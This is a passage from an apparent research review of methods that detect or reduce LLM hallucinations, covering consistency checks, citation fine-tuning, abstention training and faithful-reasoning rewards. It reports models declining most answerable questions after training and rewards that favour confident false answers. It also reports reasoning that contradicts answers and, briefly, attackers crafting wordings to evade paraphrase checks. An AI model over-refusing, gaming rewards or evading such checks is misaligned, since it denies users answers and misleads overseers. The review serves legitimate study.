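To test this on errors that a model repeats, Liew and colleagues sampled five answers per question at temperature 1 and kept only the questions on which the answers largely agreed. The table compares the method's AUROC with those of semantic entropy and the best of the six other detectors they tried.

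| Model | Questions | Semantic entropy | Best other detector | EPGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | TriviaQA | 0.687 | 0.687 | 0.698 |
| Llama-2-7B | SQuAD | 0.584 | 0.622 | 0.737 |
| Llama-2-7B | Natural Questions | 0.612 | 0.675 | 0.702 |
| Llama-3-8B | TriviaQA | 0.663 | 0.695 | 0.719 |
| Llama-3-8B | SQuAD | 0.592 | 0.664 | 0.782 |
| Llama-3-8B | Natural Questions | 0.715 | 0.761 | 0.766 |

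EPGS scored highest in every comparison, but its lead was about 12 points on SQuAD and 3 points or less elsewhere. Semantic entropy would have scored close to 0.5 throughout if every set of answers had been unanimous. It did not, so the selection probably included at least some errors that were not fully stubborn.

EPGS's lead may also depend on how Liew and colleagues decided which answers were correct. In a wider trial of all answers, EPGS was best in all 12 comparisons when they marked answers by similarity of meaning, but in only 6 when they marked by shared words. They attribute the drop to the shared-word rule, which they say penalizes valid paraphrases. They report the test on stubborn errors only with answers marked by meaning.

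Direct measurements of curvature give the hypothesis some support. Curvature was on average 2.5 times as high for 50 stubborn errors from Llama-3-8B as for 50 facts. The main experiments are less closely linked to the theory, because the derivation assumes a small disturbance, while the noise used with Llama-3-8B was about 14 times as large as the question's own representation.

Liew and colleagues also replaced the noise with a paraphrase of the question and compared gradients as before. This lowered AUROC in five of six settings, for example from 0.813 to 0.762 for Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA. EPGS requires access to the model's weights, and it is poorly suited to code or long arguments because it relies on named entities. It may also flag true but rare facts, because a model may have to memorize those too.

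### Training a model to vary its errors

Li, Dai and Li fine-tune the model to make its errors easier to detect. Each training question comes with several correct answers that have the same meaning but different wording. An optional second stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model to generate lists of varied answers rather than near-copies. They hope the model will vary only the wording when it has learned the fact, and also vary the content when it hasn't.

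In one of their examples, the original model was asked nine times what colour the Denver Broncos wore in Super Bowl 50, and it answered "Orange" every time. The correct answer is white. After fine-tuning, the nine answers varied, as intended, and included deep blue, black and gold, and silver and white. The model was no more accurate on this question, but semantic entropy can now flag the error because the answers disagree.

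Across three models and three sets of questions, the two stages together raised the AUROC of semantic entropy by 4.9 points on average. Ordinary fine-tuning with one answer per question raised it by 2.4 points, so about half of the gain does not come from variety. Li and colleagues also report the share of wrong answers accepted when the threshold accepts 80% of right answers. On NQ-open this share was 33.7% before fine-tuning on varied answers and 19.0% after it. On SQuAD it fell by about eight points, to 22.4%.

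The first stage can make the model less accurate. LLaMA3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 69% to 61%, and the other two models lost 4 to 7 points. DPO alone avoided this loss on TriviaQA and still raised AUROC by an average of 3.4 points across the nine settings, so it looks like the safer choice.

A developer could avoid the risk by keeping the original model for answers and using the fine-tuned copy only to measure entropy. In that setup, the copy's entropy had a higher AUROC than the original model's entropy in only four of nine settings. Either way, the developer must be able to train the model.

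### A check that needs only the model's answers

*UHP Detection* (Ezzati, Rezaee and colleagues, 2026) needs no internal access, but its method covers only yes-or-no questions about images. It turns the question into a statement and its negation, such as "There is a cat in the image" and "There is no cat in the image". The model judges rewordings of both statements against the original image, then both statements against altered copies of it. A model that accepts a statement should reject its negation, so an error that is consistent across rewordings can still show up as a contradiction.

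A small classifier combines 14 measures of agreement from these judgements into a verdict. Ezzati and colleagues report AUROC gains of up to 18.7 points over the best earlier method that uses only outputs. The classifier learns from labelled errors, so part of its advantage may come from the labels, which an ordinary consistency test doesn't use. Their results also don't show how well the negation check would work on text alone.

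### Right answers that vary

Consistency tests also flag correct answers when a question has more than one. In an example from Li and colleagues, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct was asked where hydrogen peroxide in the body comes from. Its main answer, that the body's cells produce it, was correct. Its further samples included "Certain cells", "The phagocytes" and a sentence that named neutrophils. These answers are compatible, because neutrophils are a kind of phagocyte and phagocytes are cells. But semantic entropy groups two answers only if each follows from the other, so it counts three meanings and reports high uncertainty. Checking only for contradictions should raise fewer of these false alarms.

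Other questions are ambiguous. The border between India and Pakistan is called the Line of Control in Kashmir and the International Border elsewhere, so a model that gives either name hasn't necessarily made anything up. Ganesh and colleagues found that on TruthfulQA, Llama3-8B-Instruct gave inconsistent answers mostly when a question needed clarification or when the expected reply was unusual, such as "I have no comment". For "What is the best medicine?", it alternated between answering "laughter" and saying that it depends on the condition. For these questions, a product would do better to ask the user what they mean than to warn of a hallucination, but disagreement among answers doesn't show which response is appropriate.

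Rewording can also cause false alarms when it changes what a question means. Suppose that 5% of the rewordings that pass the filter have a different right answer from the original question. A set of ten will then contain at least one such faulty rewording about 40% of the time, and a rule that flags any disagreement would raise a false alarm in most of those cases. SAC3's threshold of 0.5 is much less prone to this, because about half of the rewordings would have to be faulty. However, a high threshold also misses errors that only a few rewordings expose.

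### When someone chooses the wording

*SECA* (2025) shows that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can make a model hallucinate. A deliberate search can find misleading wordings that a random sample would rarely include. If 2% of the natural wordings of a question produce a wrong answer, ten random rewordings will miss all of them 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). Agreement among random rewordings is therefore evidence about typical wordings, but it doesn't rule out that another wording would cause a hallucination.

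The test has a better chance of working when the user's original question is the one with misleading wording. A self-check repeats that wording and will tend to get the same wrong answer. SAC3 rephrases the question, so most of the new answers should be right and conflict with the original.

This advantage is a prediction, because the SAC3 trial did not include wordings found by searching for ones that mislead the model. It would disappear if the paraphrases kept the phrase that causes the error. An attacker who knew about the test could also search for a wording that misleads the model even when paraphrased.

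## Training experiments: teaching a model to cite, quote and decline

Fine-tuning can greatly increase how often a model's citations support what it writes. In a 2023 trial at Google, fine-tuning raised the share of sentences with adequate citations by 5 to 37 percentage points compared with prompting the same model, but the answers became little more accurate. In later experiments that also taught models to decline to answer, some models declined far too often and others never did.

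The methods differ mainly in who or what judges the training examples. To compare them, suppose a model is asked which network first aired *Seinfeld*, and a search returns two pages. The history page states that NBC broadcast the pilot on 5 July 1989. The cast page states that Jason Alexander played George Costanza but doesn't mention a network.

### GopherCite: human ratings and verbatim quotes

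*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, which the AI company DeepMind built from Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model. The system sends the user's question to Google Search and gives the model text from the results. The model then writes a short answer, the title of a page and a quote from that page. For the *Seinfeld* question, a good output is "NBC", followed by the title of the history page and its sentence about the pilot. Software can ensure that the quote is genuine by restricting the model to tokens that continue an exact passage of the source.

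No good training data of this kind existed, so Menick and colleagues prompted Gopher with a few examples to produce tens of thousands of candidate answers. Paid raters judged an answer plausible if it was a reasonable reply to the question, and supported if the quote was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. The researchers fine-tuned Gopher on about 5,000 answers that met both standards, stopping after only 60 training steps to keep the model's general abilities intact.

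Raters also compared pairs of answers to the same question. A smaller model learned from 33,242 of these comparisons to predict which answer a rater would prefer. This reward model should give "NBC" a higher score with the sentence about the pilot than with the sentence about Jason Alexander.

The researchers used the reward model's scores in three ways. The system could write up to 64 answers and show only the highest-scoring one. It could reply "I don't know" if even that answer scored below a threshold. The researchers also used the scores for reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

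Raters then judged answers to 115 questions from Natural Questions and 121 from ELI5, a set of requests for simple explanations posted on Reddit. The table gives the share of answers that were both plausible and supported.

| Training | Answer shown | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | First | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Supervised, then reinforcement | First | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Supervised | Best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
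| Supervised, then reinforcement | Best of 64 (ELI5: best of 16) | 74.8% | 66.9% |

On Natural Questions, the short answers and supporting Wikipedia passages that human annotators chose scored 83.5%. On ELI5, the best baseline scored 42.1%. It used Gopher with prompting alone and matched a quote to each answer afterwards. Each figure has a margin of error of six to eight points, so the order of the last two rows on Natural Questions is uncertain, but choosing among many answers clearly helped more there than reinforcement learning did. Menick and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning made the model's answers less varied, leaving less to choose from.

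When the system declined the 30% of questions with the lowest scores, the share of good answers among the rest rose above 90% on Natural Questions and above 80% on ELI5. Out of 100 Natural Questions, that means about 63 good answers, 7 bad ones and 30 refusals, compared with 80 good and 20 bad before. Declining therefore removed about 13 bad answers but also 17 good ones. The trade-off was better on ELI5, where declining removed about 19 bad answers and 11 good ones.

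On questions unlike those it was trained on, GopherCite often gave answers that were supported but not true. On TruthfulQA, raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.4% true. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Few pages state that Red Bull does not make wings grow, so a model that must quote something has no evidence for the true answer. Gopher without documents was truthful 31.0% of the time, partly because it more often gave uninformative replies.

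### AGREE: an entailment model in place of human raters

Human ratings are expensive, so Ye, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Large Language Model Adaptation for Improved Grounding and Citation Generation*, replaced them with TRUE, an entailment model with 11 billion parameters. Their method, AGREE, needs only questions, not reference answers. They used 4,500 from Natural Questions, FEVER (whose questions are claims) and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer).

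1. Retrieve five passages.
2. Have the base model write four answers from them.
3. Use TRUE to score how well each passage supports each sentence, from 0 to 1.
4. Cite the best passage for a sentence if its score is above 0.7. Put the sentence on a list of unsupported sentences if no passage scores above 0.5.
5. Keep the answer whose sentences have the highest average support.
6. Fine-tune the base model to write that answer, with its citations and its list of unsupported sentences.

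With the two *Seinfeld* pages and invented scores, one answer might come out like this:

| Sentence | History page | Cast page | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC first aired *Seinfeld*. | 0.96 | 0.02 | Cites the history page |
| Jason Alexander played George. | 0.03 | 0.94 | Cites the cast page |
| The pilot aired in the evening. | 0.58 | 0.02 | No citation, not listed |
| The show ran for nine seasons. | 0.05 | 0.08 | Listed as unsupported |

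A sentence that scores between 0.5 and 0.7 gets neither a citation nor a warning. One printed training example asks whether Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, could have looked down on the bald spot of Frankenstein's monster. The example lists Wadlow's height as unsupported, but the opening sentence, which answers "yes", is neither cited nor listed, possibly because it scored in that range. A model can learn from such an example to leave its main conclusion without evidence.

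When the finished model answers a question, the system searches again with the unsupported sentences on the list as queries, so "The show ran for nine seasons" might lead to an episode guide. The model then writes a new answer from the passages it has already cited and the new ones. If the list is empty, the system looks for more passages on the original question. Ye and colleagues allowed four rounds.

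The method was tested on text-bison-001, a Google model available only through an API, and on Llama-2-13B. The baseline was the same model with a few worked examples in its prompt. Citation recall is the share of sentences fully supported by their cited passages, according to TRUE. The metric for answer quality varies by dataset, but always compares the answer with a reference answer.

| Questions | Model | Recall: prompted | Recall: trained | Recall: trained, new searches | Answer score: prompted | Answer score: trained | Answer score: trained, new searches |
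|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | text-bison | 52.1 | 67.9 | 70.1 | 47.6 | 50.0 | 53.1 |
| Natural Questions | Llama-2 | 42.8 | 50.5 | 62.0 | 45.8 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| StrategyQA | text-bison | 13.6 | 33.4 | 39.2 | 74.5 | 74.1 | 74.9 |
| StrategyQA | Llama-2 | 20.6 | 25.5 | 30.2 | 65.5 | 65.0 | 64.6 |
| ASQA | text-bison | 47.3 | 65.9 | 73.2 | 39.5 | 39.5 | 40.9 |
| ASQA | Llama-2 | 38.2 | 50.2 | 64.0 | 35.2 | 35.7 | 39.4 |
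| QAMPARI | text-bison | 22.7 | 60.1 | 62.9 | 20.3 | 20.1 | 20.9 |
| QAMPARI | Llama-2 | 10.2 | 40.4 | 51.4 | 21.0 | 17.1 | 17.9 |
| Customer service | text-bison | 30.2 | 55.8 | 57.2 | – | – | – |
| Customer service | Llama-2 | 30.6 | 50.6 | 50.4 | – | – | – |

The last three datasets were not used in training. ASQA has ambiguous questions with several right answers, QAMPARI asks for lists, and the customer service questions draw on a company's documents instead of Wikipedia. Recall rose at least as much on these as on the datasets used in training, so the model's learned ability to cite carries over to new material.

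Training alone had little effect on the answer score, except on QAMPARI, where Llama-2 lost 3.9 points. The further searches helped more, especially on Natural Questions, but they quadrupled the text the model processed, from about 1,200 tokens per question to 4,800. Without them, the trained model processed fewer tokens than the prompted one, which needed 2,800 because its prompt included examples.

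The recall figures have a weakness, because TRUE both selected the training citations and scored the results. If TRUE wrongly accepts some kind of sentence, the model learns to write such sentences and is then scored well for them. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They rely on earlier work in which TRUE's judgements of citations agreed closely with human ones, and did not have people rate AGREE's own answers.

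### FRONT: quotes before the answer

GopherCite writes its answer before its quote. Since a language model produces text left to right, the quote can't influence the answer. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models*, reversed the order in a method called FRONT. For the *Seinfeld* question, the model first copies the sentence about the pilot from the history page, then writes that NBC first aired the show, citing that page.

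Huang and colleagues had ChatGPT write the training answers from five retrieved pages per question and pick out the supporting quotes. They discarded uninformative or poorly supported answers, which left about 8,000 examples, and fine-tuned Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters in two stages. In the first stage, the models learned to write quotes and then an answer. The second stage used DPO, which makes a preferred response more likely relative to a rejected one. Both responses began with the same quotes, but the preferred one continued with ChatGPT's answer and the rejected one with a small model's answer. One example of a rejected answer is "ABC first aired *Seinfeld*" after a quote that names NBC.

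The table shows the results for the 7B model. Citation F1 combines citation recall with citation precision, the share of citations that support their sentence.

| Method | ASQA | ELI5 | QAMPARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, prompted | 17.6 | 4.5 | 6.2 |
| ChatGPT, prompted | 71.2 | 48.2 | 20.4 |
| Fine-tuned without quotes | 65.6 | 41.2 | 21.4 |
| Fine-tuned, quotes first | 67.4 | 46.2 | 22.5 |
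| Quotes first, then DPO (FRONT) | 73.6 | 56.9 | 24.8 |

Most of the improvement over the base model comes from ordinary fine-tuning on good examples. Writing quotes first adds one to five points, and DPO adds another two to eleven. No model in the comparison was trained with DPO but without quotes, so it is unclear how much the quotes contribute to the DPO gain. The paper's headline improvement of 14.21% is an average of relative gains over ChatGPT. In absolute terms, FRONT leads ChatGPT by 2.4, 8.7 and 4.4 points.

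All three datasets differ from the training questions, so these gains also extend beyond the training domain. But FRONT's answers contained less of what the questions asked for. On ELI5, they covered 9.2% of the claims in the reference answers, while ChatGPT's covered 12.5%. On QAMPARI, where a model gets full marks for five correct items, FRONT scored 11.5 and ChatGPT 20.3. Even the model fine-tuned without quotes did slightly better than FRONT, with 9.6% on ELI5 and 12.9 on QAMPARI.

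### Why more support is not a guarantee

FRONT sometimes gives quotes that are not from the page it names. Annotators checked the quotes in 50 responses from each dataset and found that 94% on ASQA, 92% on ELI5 and 86% on QAMPARI came from the named page. ChatGPT's quotes in the training data were genuine 93% of the time, so FRONT was trained on some false examples.

GopherCite can rule out false quotes because its software blocks any token that would depart from the source. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights to make well-supported text more probable on average, but any given answer may still contain unsupported text. Software can't block unsupported claims the way it blocks false quotes, because no simple rule can decide whether a passage supports a claim. GopherCite's quotes, though genuine, failed to support some of its answers.

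Longer answers are more likely to contain an unsupported sentence. With new searches, text-bison reached a citation recall of about 73% on ASQA. If each sentence had a 73% chance of support, independently of the others, a four-sentence answer would be fully supported 28% of the time (0.73⁴). In practice, support probably varies more between questions than within an answer, which would make fully supported answers more common than that. Recall also varies with the kind of question. The same model's recall was 39% on StrategyQA, where many answers require an inference that no passage states.

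### Trust-Align: examples of when to decline

Training a model only on good answers does not teach it to decline. Huang and colleagues even removed uninformative answers from their data. Song and colleagues addressed this problem with a dataset called Trust-Align. *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (Sim, Pala and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset and uses it as a baseline, and several researchers worked on both projects. Trust-Align's questions come from ASQA, QAMPARI and ELI5. Each example pairs a preferred response with a rejected one, both written by models such as GPT-4.

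If the input contains both *Seinfeld* pages, the preferred response is "NBC" with a citation to the history page. The rejected response might cite the cast page, or apologise for finding no answer. If the input contains only the cast page, the apology is preferred and "NBC" is rejected, even though it is the correct answer. Training uses about 10,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning and 17,000 pairs for DPO.

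The matching test gives a Trust-Score, the average of three F1 scores. The first measures correct answers, counting only facts that the documents contain, and the second measures citations. The third measures whether the model declines at the right times, and is the average of an F1 for answering and an F1 for declining. This third score needs careful interpretation because it depends on how many questions the documents can answer. In the ELI5 test, they contain an answer to only 207 of 1,000 questions, so a model that declines everything scores 44 out of 100, compared with 17 for a model that answers everything.

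### Ground-GRPO: rewards that a program can compute

Sim and colleagues wanted to train models without thousands of answers from GPT-4. Their method, Ground-GRPO, uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to the same question, eight in this case, and a program gives each a reward *r*. Training then makes a response more or less likely according to its advantage:

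advantage = (r − average r of the group) / standard deviation of r in the group

Responses with above-average rewards become more likely, and the others less likely. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

The training data records whether the documents contain an answer, and the rewards depend on this. A response earns 2 points for putting its reasoning and its answer in separate marked sections. The other rewards, applied to the *Seinfeld* question, are as follows.

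| Pages given | Response | Format | Right to answer or decline | Correct answer | Citation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | NBC, cites history page | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Both | NBC, cites cast page | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| Both | ABC, cites history page | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Both | Declines | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Cast page only | Declines | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
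| Cast page only | NBC | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

These numbers determine how cautious the model should become. Let *q* be the chance that the documents contain an answer, and *c* the chance that the model then gives it correctly with a proper citation. Beyond the 2 points for format, answering earns *q* × (0.5 + *c*) on average, and declining earns 1 − *q*. Answering therefore has the higher expected reward when

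q > 1 / (1.5 + c)

If the model always reads its documents correctly, *c* is 1 and it should answer whenever *q* is above 40%. That threshold is low for a product where unsupported answers do harm. A developer could raise it by penalizing the model for answering when the documents contain no answer.

Training has two stages. In the first, the model sees 300 questions that the documents answer, and the reward covers only format, correctness and citations. In the second, it sees 3,000 questions, half of them unanswerable, and the full set of rewards applies. Sim and colleagues argue that the rewards are too noisy for a model to learn everything at once. Using both stages beat the second stage alone in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, with an average gain of 6.8% in Trust-Score.

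Across ASQA, QAMPARI and ELI5, the method raised the Trust-Score by an average of 11.5 points for models that reason before answering and 7.0 points for instruction-tuned models that answer directly. The next table shows the results on ExpertQA, a set of questions with long answers that was not used in training.

| Model | Training | Share answered | Correct answers | Declining at the right times | Citations | Trust-Score |
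|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, direct | None | 98.6% | 37.0 | 26.0 | 54.2 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, direct | Trust-Align, supervised | 19.6% | 33.0 | 68.4 | 58.9 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, direct | Trust-Align, with DPO | 34.3% | 29.5 | 70.1 | 60.2 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, direct | Ground-GRPO | 29.1% | 29.6 | 70.6 | 82.5 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | None | 82.6% | 40.3 | 43.7 | 42.7 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | Ground-GRPO | 52.7% | 39.6 | 60.9 | 57.1 | 52.6 |
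| Llama-3.1-8B, direct | None | 90.4% | 36.2 | 34.3 | 48.2 | 39.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, direct | Trust-Align, supervised | 23.9% | 26.8 | 69.9 | 62.0 | 52.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, direct | Trust-Align, with DPO | 7.0% | 17.3 | 57.3 | 75.1 | 49.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, direct | Ground-GRPO | 100% | 19.3 | 23.9 | 47.5 | 30.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | None | 98.0% | 33.0 | 26.6 | 23.5 | 27.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | Ground-GRPO | 45.5% | 38.0 | 63.8 | 39.4 | 47.1 |

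About 31% of these questions have an answer in the documents, a share inferred from the score of 23.9 for a model that never declines. Before training, all the models answered far too many questions. After Trust-Align with DPO, Llama-3.1 answered only 7%, so it refused most of the questions it could have answered, and its score for correct answers fell by half. Its citations improved at the same time, so a developer who looked only at citation quality would miss the loss.

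Ground-GRPO had the opposite effect on the same Llama model. The model had answered only 1% to 4% of questions on the three training datasets, but after Ground-GRPO it answered everything. The rewards may explain this change. If a model declines an answerable question seven times out of eight and answers "ABC" once, the false answer has the highest reward in the group, so training makes it more likely. Once the model always answers, all eight responses to an unanswerable question can earn the same reward, and when they do, training doesn't teach it to decline again.

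Sim and colleagues recommend reasoning models for answering from documents. Their average scores support this, but Qwen3-8B without reasoning has the best score in the table. The method's effect is also unpredictable. Qwen3-4B's Trust-Score on ExpertQA rose from 40.7 to 46.4 with reasoning but fell from 38.1 to 35.2 without it.

The penalty for bad citations also affected how often the models declined to answer. When the researchers removed it, the two Qwen3 models they tested answered nearly every question. On QAMPARI, the 8B model's score for declining at the right times fell from 68.0 to 22.8, exactly what a model that never declines would get.

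Applying Ground-GRPO after Trust-Align raised the Trust-Score on ELI5 by about 4 points but lowered it on QAMPARI by 7 to 10. The researchers suspect that the strict rewards led models to list only one or two safe items when the documents contained more, though small differences in format may also have lowered the scores. Neither they nor Ye and colleagues tested whether training weakened unrelated abilities, such as writing code.

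### Rewarding faithful reasoning

Sometimes a trained model's reasoning contradicted its answer. When asked who has scored the most goals in world football, one model identified Josef Bican, with 805 goals, in its reasoning, but then replied that it had found no answer. Sim and colleagues added a reward for reasoning that entails the final decision. This improved agreement between reasoning and decision by 8% on average, but lowered the Trust-Score by 1.2%.

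The reverse problem is a correct answer reached through false reasoning. Suppose a model with both *Seinfeld* pages reasons, "The history page names NBC. The cast page says ABC rejected the show. So the answer is NBC." The second sentence is invented, but rewarding the final answer reinforces all three. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in small reasoning models. On questions about news articles, 67% of answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B were faithful to the article, but only 6% of its chains of reasoning had no unfaithful sentences. That share was 39% when counting only the sentences that mattered for the answer.

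FaithRL adds two things to GRPO. When the final answer is correct, a classifier checks each sentence of the reasoning against the documents and gives it +1 if it is faithful and −1 if it isn't. When the answer is wrong, the whole response gets the same low reward. FaithRL also cuts the reasoning off just before the first unfaithful sentence and has the model continue from there. In the example, the model would keep "The history page names NBC" and write a new continuation.

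This produces two responses with the same beginning. If the original gets reward R and the new one R′, the shared beginning in effect gets the average, (R + R′)/2. The new continuation gets an extra (R′ − R)/2, and the old one loses the same amount. Training can therefore penalise the invented sentence without penalising the sound one before it.

The table shows the 1.5B model's averages over five sets of questions with documents. Another language model judged faithfulness, and accuracy measures word overlap with the reference answer. FSPO is an earlier method that averages the scores of all the steps.

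| Training | Faithful answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 44.9 |
| GRPO | 77.3% | 38.7 |
| FSPO | 69.5% | 54.2 |
| FaithRL | 79.8% | 62.3 |

Ordinary GRPO made answers more faithful but less accurate. FaithRL improved both, although its lead over GRPO in faithfulness is only 2.5 points.

Nie and colleagues also tried to show that unfaithful reasoning does harm even when the answer is right. They had GPT-5.2 write new questions about the false steps in such cases, and found that 59% of these questions led the 1.5B model to an unfaithful answer. That figure probably overstates the ordinary risk, because for each case they kept whichever of five questions caused the most errors.

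Pham, Le and Luu (2026) tested a similar reward on larger models in *GRACE*, which is mainly a collection of reasoning steps labelled for faithfulness to the given documents. In its test set, half of the chains with at least one unfaithful step still reached the right answer. The researchers trained a reward model on 6,915 chains with 29,612 steps, labelled by three language models. They then trained Qwen3 models with GRPO, rewarding either the final answer alone or both the final answer and faithful steps.

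| Model | Reward | Logic questions | Questions about facts | Faithful steps (Qwen judge) | Faithful steps (Gemma judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | No training | 50.7 | 17.7 | 67.7 | 68.2 |
| 1.7B | Answer only | 53.5 | 39.1 | 63.6 | 64.8 |
| 1.7B | Answer and steps | 56.0 | 40.1 | 74.6 | 74.1 |
| 4B | No training | 69.5 | 49.1 | 77.3 | 74.3 |
| 4B | Answer only | 70.2 | 53.8 | 77.7 | 75.6 |
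| 4B | Answer and steps | 72.3 | 55.2 | 78.7 | 76.2 |
| 8B | No training | 69.7 | 53.2 | 78.3 | 78.4 |
| 8B | Answer only | 73.5 | 60.2 | 76.1 | 77.5 |
| 8B | Answer and steps | 73.9 | 63.5 | 79.1 | 79.8 |

Rewarding only the answer made the 1.7B and 8B models more accurate but their reasoning less faithful. The added reward reversed the loss of faithfulness and raised accuracy a little further. Compared with the answer-only reward, it improved faithfulness by 9 to 11 points for the smallest model but only 1 to 3 points for the others.

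Qwen3.5-27B, one of the two faithfulness judges, had also helped label the data for the reward model, so its scores may partly reflect how well the trained models learned its preferences. The Gemma judge's scores showed gains of similar size, though a model from the same family had also helped with the labels. Both sets of scores cover the same two kinds of question as the labelled data, so they don't show whether the more faithful reasoning would carry over to other subjects.

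## Experiments that remove, alter or falsify the evidence

A model that answers from its documents should stop answering when someone deletes the sentence that contains the answer. In a 2026 test, open models still answered in 12% to 85% of such cases, depending on the model. Training on pairs of passages, one with the key evidence and one without, corrected much of this, but the trained models also repeated false passages more often. Similarly, a model can cite a page that supports its answer without having used that page.

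### One question, with and without its evidence

*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026; not the SAC3 team) introduces PFaithBench, a benchmark built from pairs of passages, one sufficient to answer a question and one not. For the question of when Massachusetts first required children to go to school, the sufficient passage mentions the start of compulsory education "in Massachusetts in 1852", and the insufficient one is identical except that it omits those four words. Earlier benchmarks such as FaithEval (Ming and colleagues, 2025) also include unanswerable questions, but they generally use different questions for different conditions, so a model's score could drop because the questions are harder, not because evidence is missing.

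The benchmark has 3,344 pairs. For 1,000 questions that need facts from several passages, the researchers replaced one of those passages with an irrelevant one. For 762 questions from SQuAD, a language model removed or obscured the answer, and two postgraduate students rejected rewrites that still revealed it. The other 1,582 pairs come from 791 questions in the ConFiQA dataset, which gives each question one accurate passage and one with invented facts.

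Zhang and colleagues prompted each model to answer only from the passages and otherwise to reply "I don't know". They count 39 models, but 12 of these are repeat runs with reasoning mode switched on, so there are 27 distinct models. All are open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, the newest from April 2026. The table gives averages over the four parts of the benchmark. The last column is the share of pairs on which the model answered correctly with the evidence and declined without it.

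| Model | Answers without evidence | Declines despite evidence | Right answer with evidence | Both halves right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.7% | 8.7% | 65.3% | 33.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.6% | 7.7% | 72.8% | 49.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.0% | 7.5% | 76.5% | 57.6% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 12.2% | 48.4% | 37.9% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning | 17.3% | 8.6% | 78.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, direct | 27.9% | 6.4% | 78.5% | 55.2% |
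| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning | 56.6% | 2.1% | 81.4% | 33.8% |

Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning had the best score but still failed more than a third of the pairs. By these averages, in 34 of the 39 runs (the paper says 35), the model answered when evidence was missing more often than it declined when evidence was present. Reasoning made this worse in 10 of the 12 models tested with and without it, which counts against the advice of Sim and colleagues to use reasoning models for answering from documents. Zhang and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the cause is training that rewards only correct answers. Kalai and colleagues similarly blame grading.

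Some unsupported answers were true, because the model already knew them. Within each model family, 15% to 41% of the answers given without evidence matched the reference answer. These figures somewhat understate the share of true answers, because the reference answer is false on the pairs with invented facts. Even so, many of the unsupported answers were probably wrong.

The failure rate on questions that need several passages may be inflated. Qwen3.6-27B with reasoning answered 79% of these without the full evidence, compared with 54% of the SQuAD questions. The students rejected more than a fifth of the rewritten passages, but all 1,000 pairs made by swapping a passage stayed in. Some of these pairs may still contain enough clues to work out the answer.

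### A reward for telling the difference

Zhang and colleagues also used their pairs for training, with GRPO and a simple reward. Applied to the *Seinfeld* question, it works like this:

| Passage | Reply | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Names NBC | NBC | +1 |
| Names NBC | ABC | 0 |
| Names NBC | I don't know | −1 |
| Network deleted | I don't know | +1 |
| Network deleted | Any network | −1 |

Suppose half of the passages are sufficient and the model reads those correctly 80% of the time. The average rewards for three policies are:

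- always answering: ½ × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0) + ½ × (−1) = −0.1
- always abstaining: ½ × (−1) + ½ × 1 = 0
- answering only when the passage is sufficient: ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 1 = 0.9

When training mixes sufficient and insufficient passages, neither always answering nor always declining scores well, so the model has to learn to tell the two kinds of passage apart. An even mix worked best. If every training passage is sufficient, always answering scores 0.8, and two Llama models trained this way answered practically every question, with or without evidence. Training only on insufficient passages made models decline so often that none got a single pair fully right.

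In practice a model is often unsure whether a passage is sufficient. If *q* is the chance that it is, and *p* the model's accuracy when it is, answering has the higher expected reward when

q > 2 / (3 + p)

At 80% accuracy, the model should answer if *q* is above 53%. The equivalent threshold for Ground-GRPO is about 43%, so this reward produces a more cautious model. But the reward is lenient about misreading, because a wrong answer scores better than an abstention when the evidence is present. A version that scored both at −1 produced a similar pattern in the experiments.

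The passages also have to come in pairs. In one experiment, all the sufficient passages came from questions that need several facts, and all the insufficient ones came from SQuAD. Another experiment reversed this. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training | Several facts: answers without evidence | Several facts: declines despite evidence | SQuAD: answers without evidence | SQuAD: declines despite evidence |
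|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 6.5% | 45.4% | 6.0% |
| Only SQuAD passages insufficient | 63.4% | 2.6% | 1.4% | 61.7% |
| Only SQuAD passages sufficient | 3.3% | 95.6% | 83.2% | 1.1% |
| Both kinds for each question | 18.1% | 10.6% | 13.7% | 7.7% |

When answerable and unanswerable questions came from different datasets, the model seems to have learned to answer or decline based mostly on the type of question, and very little on whether the evidence was there. A developer who builds training data this way could miss the problem, because the model would get excellent scores on a test set built the same way.

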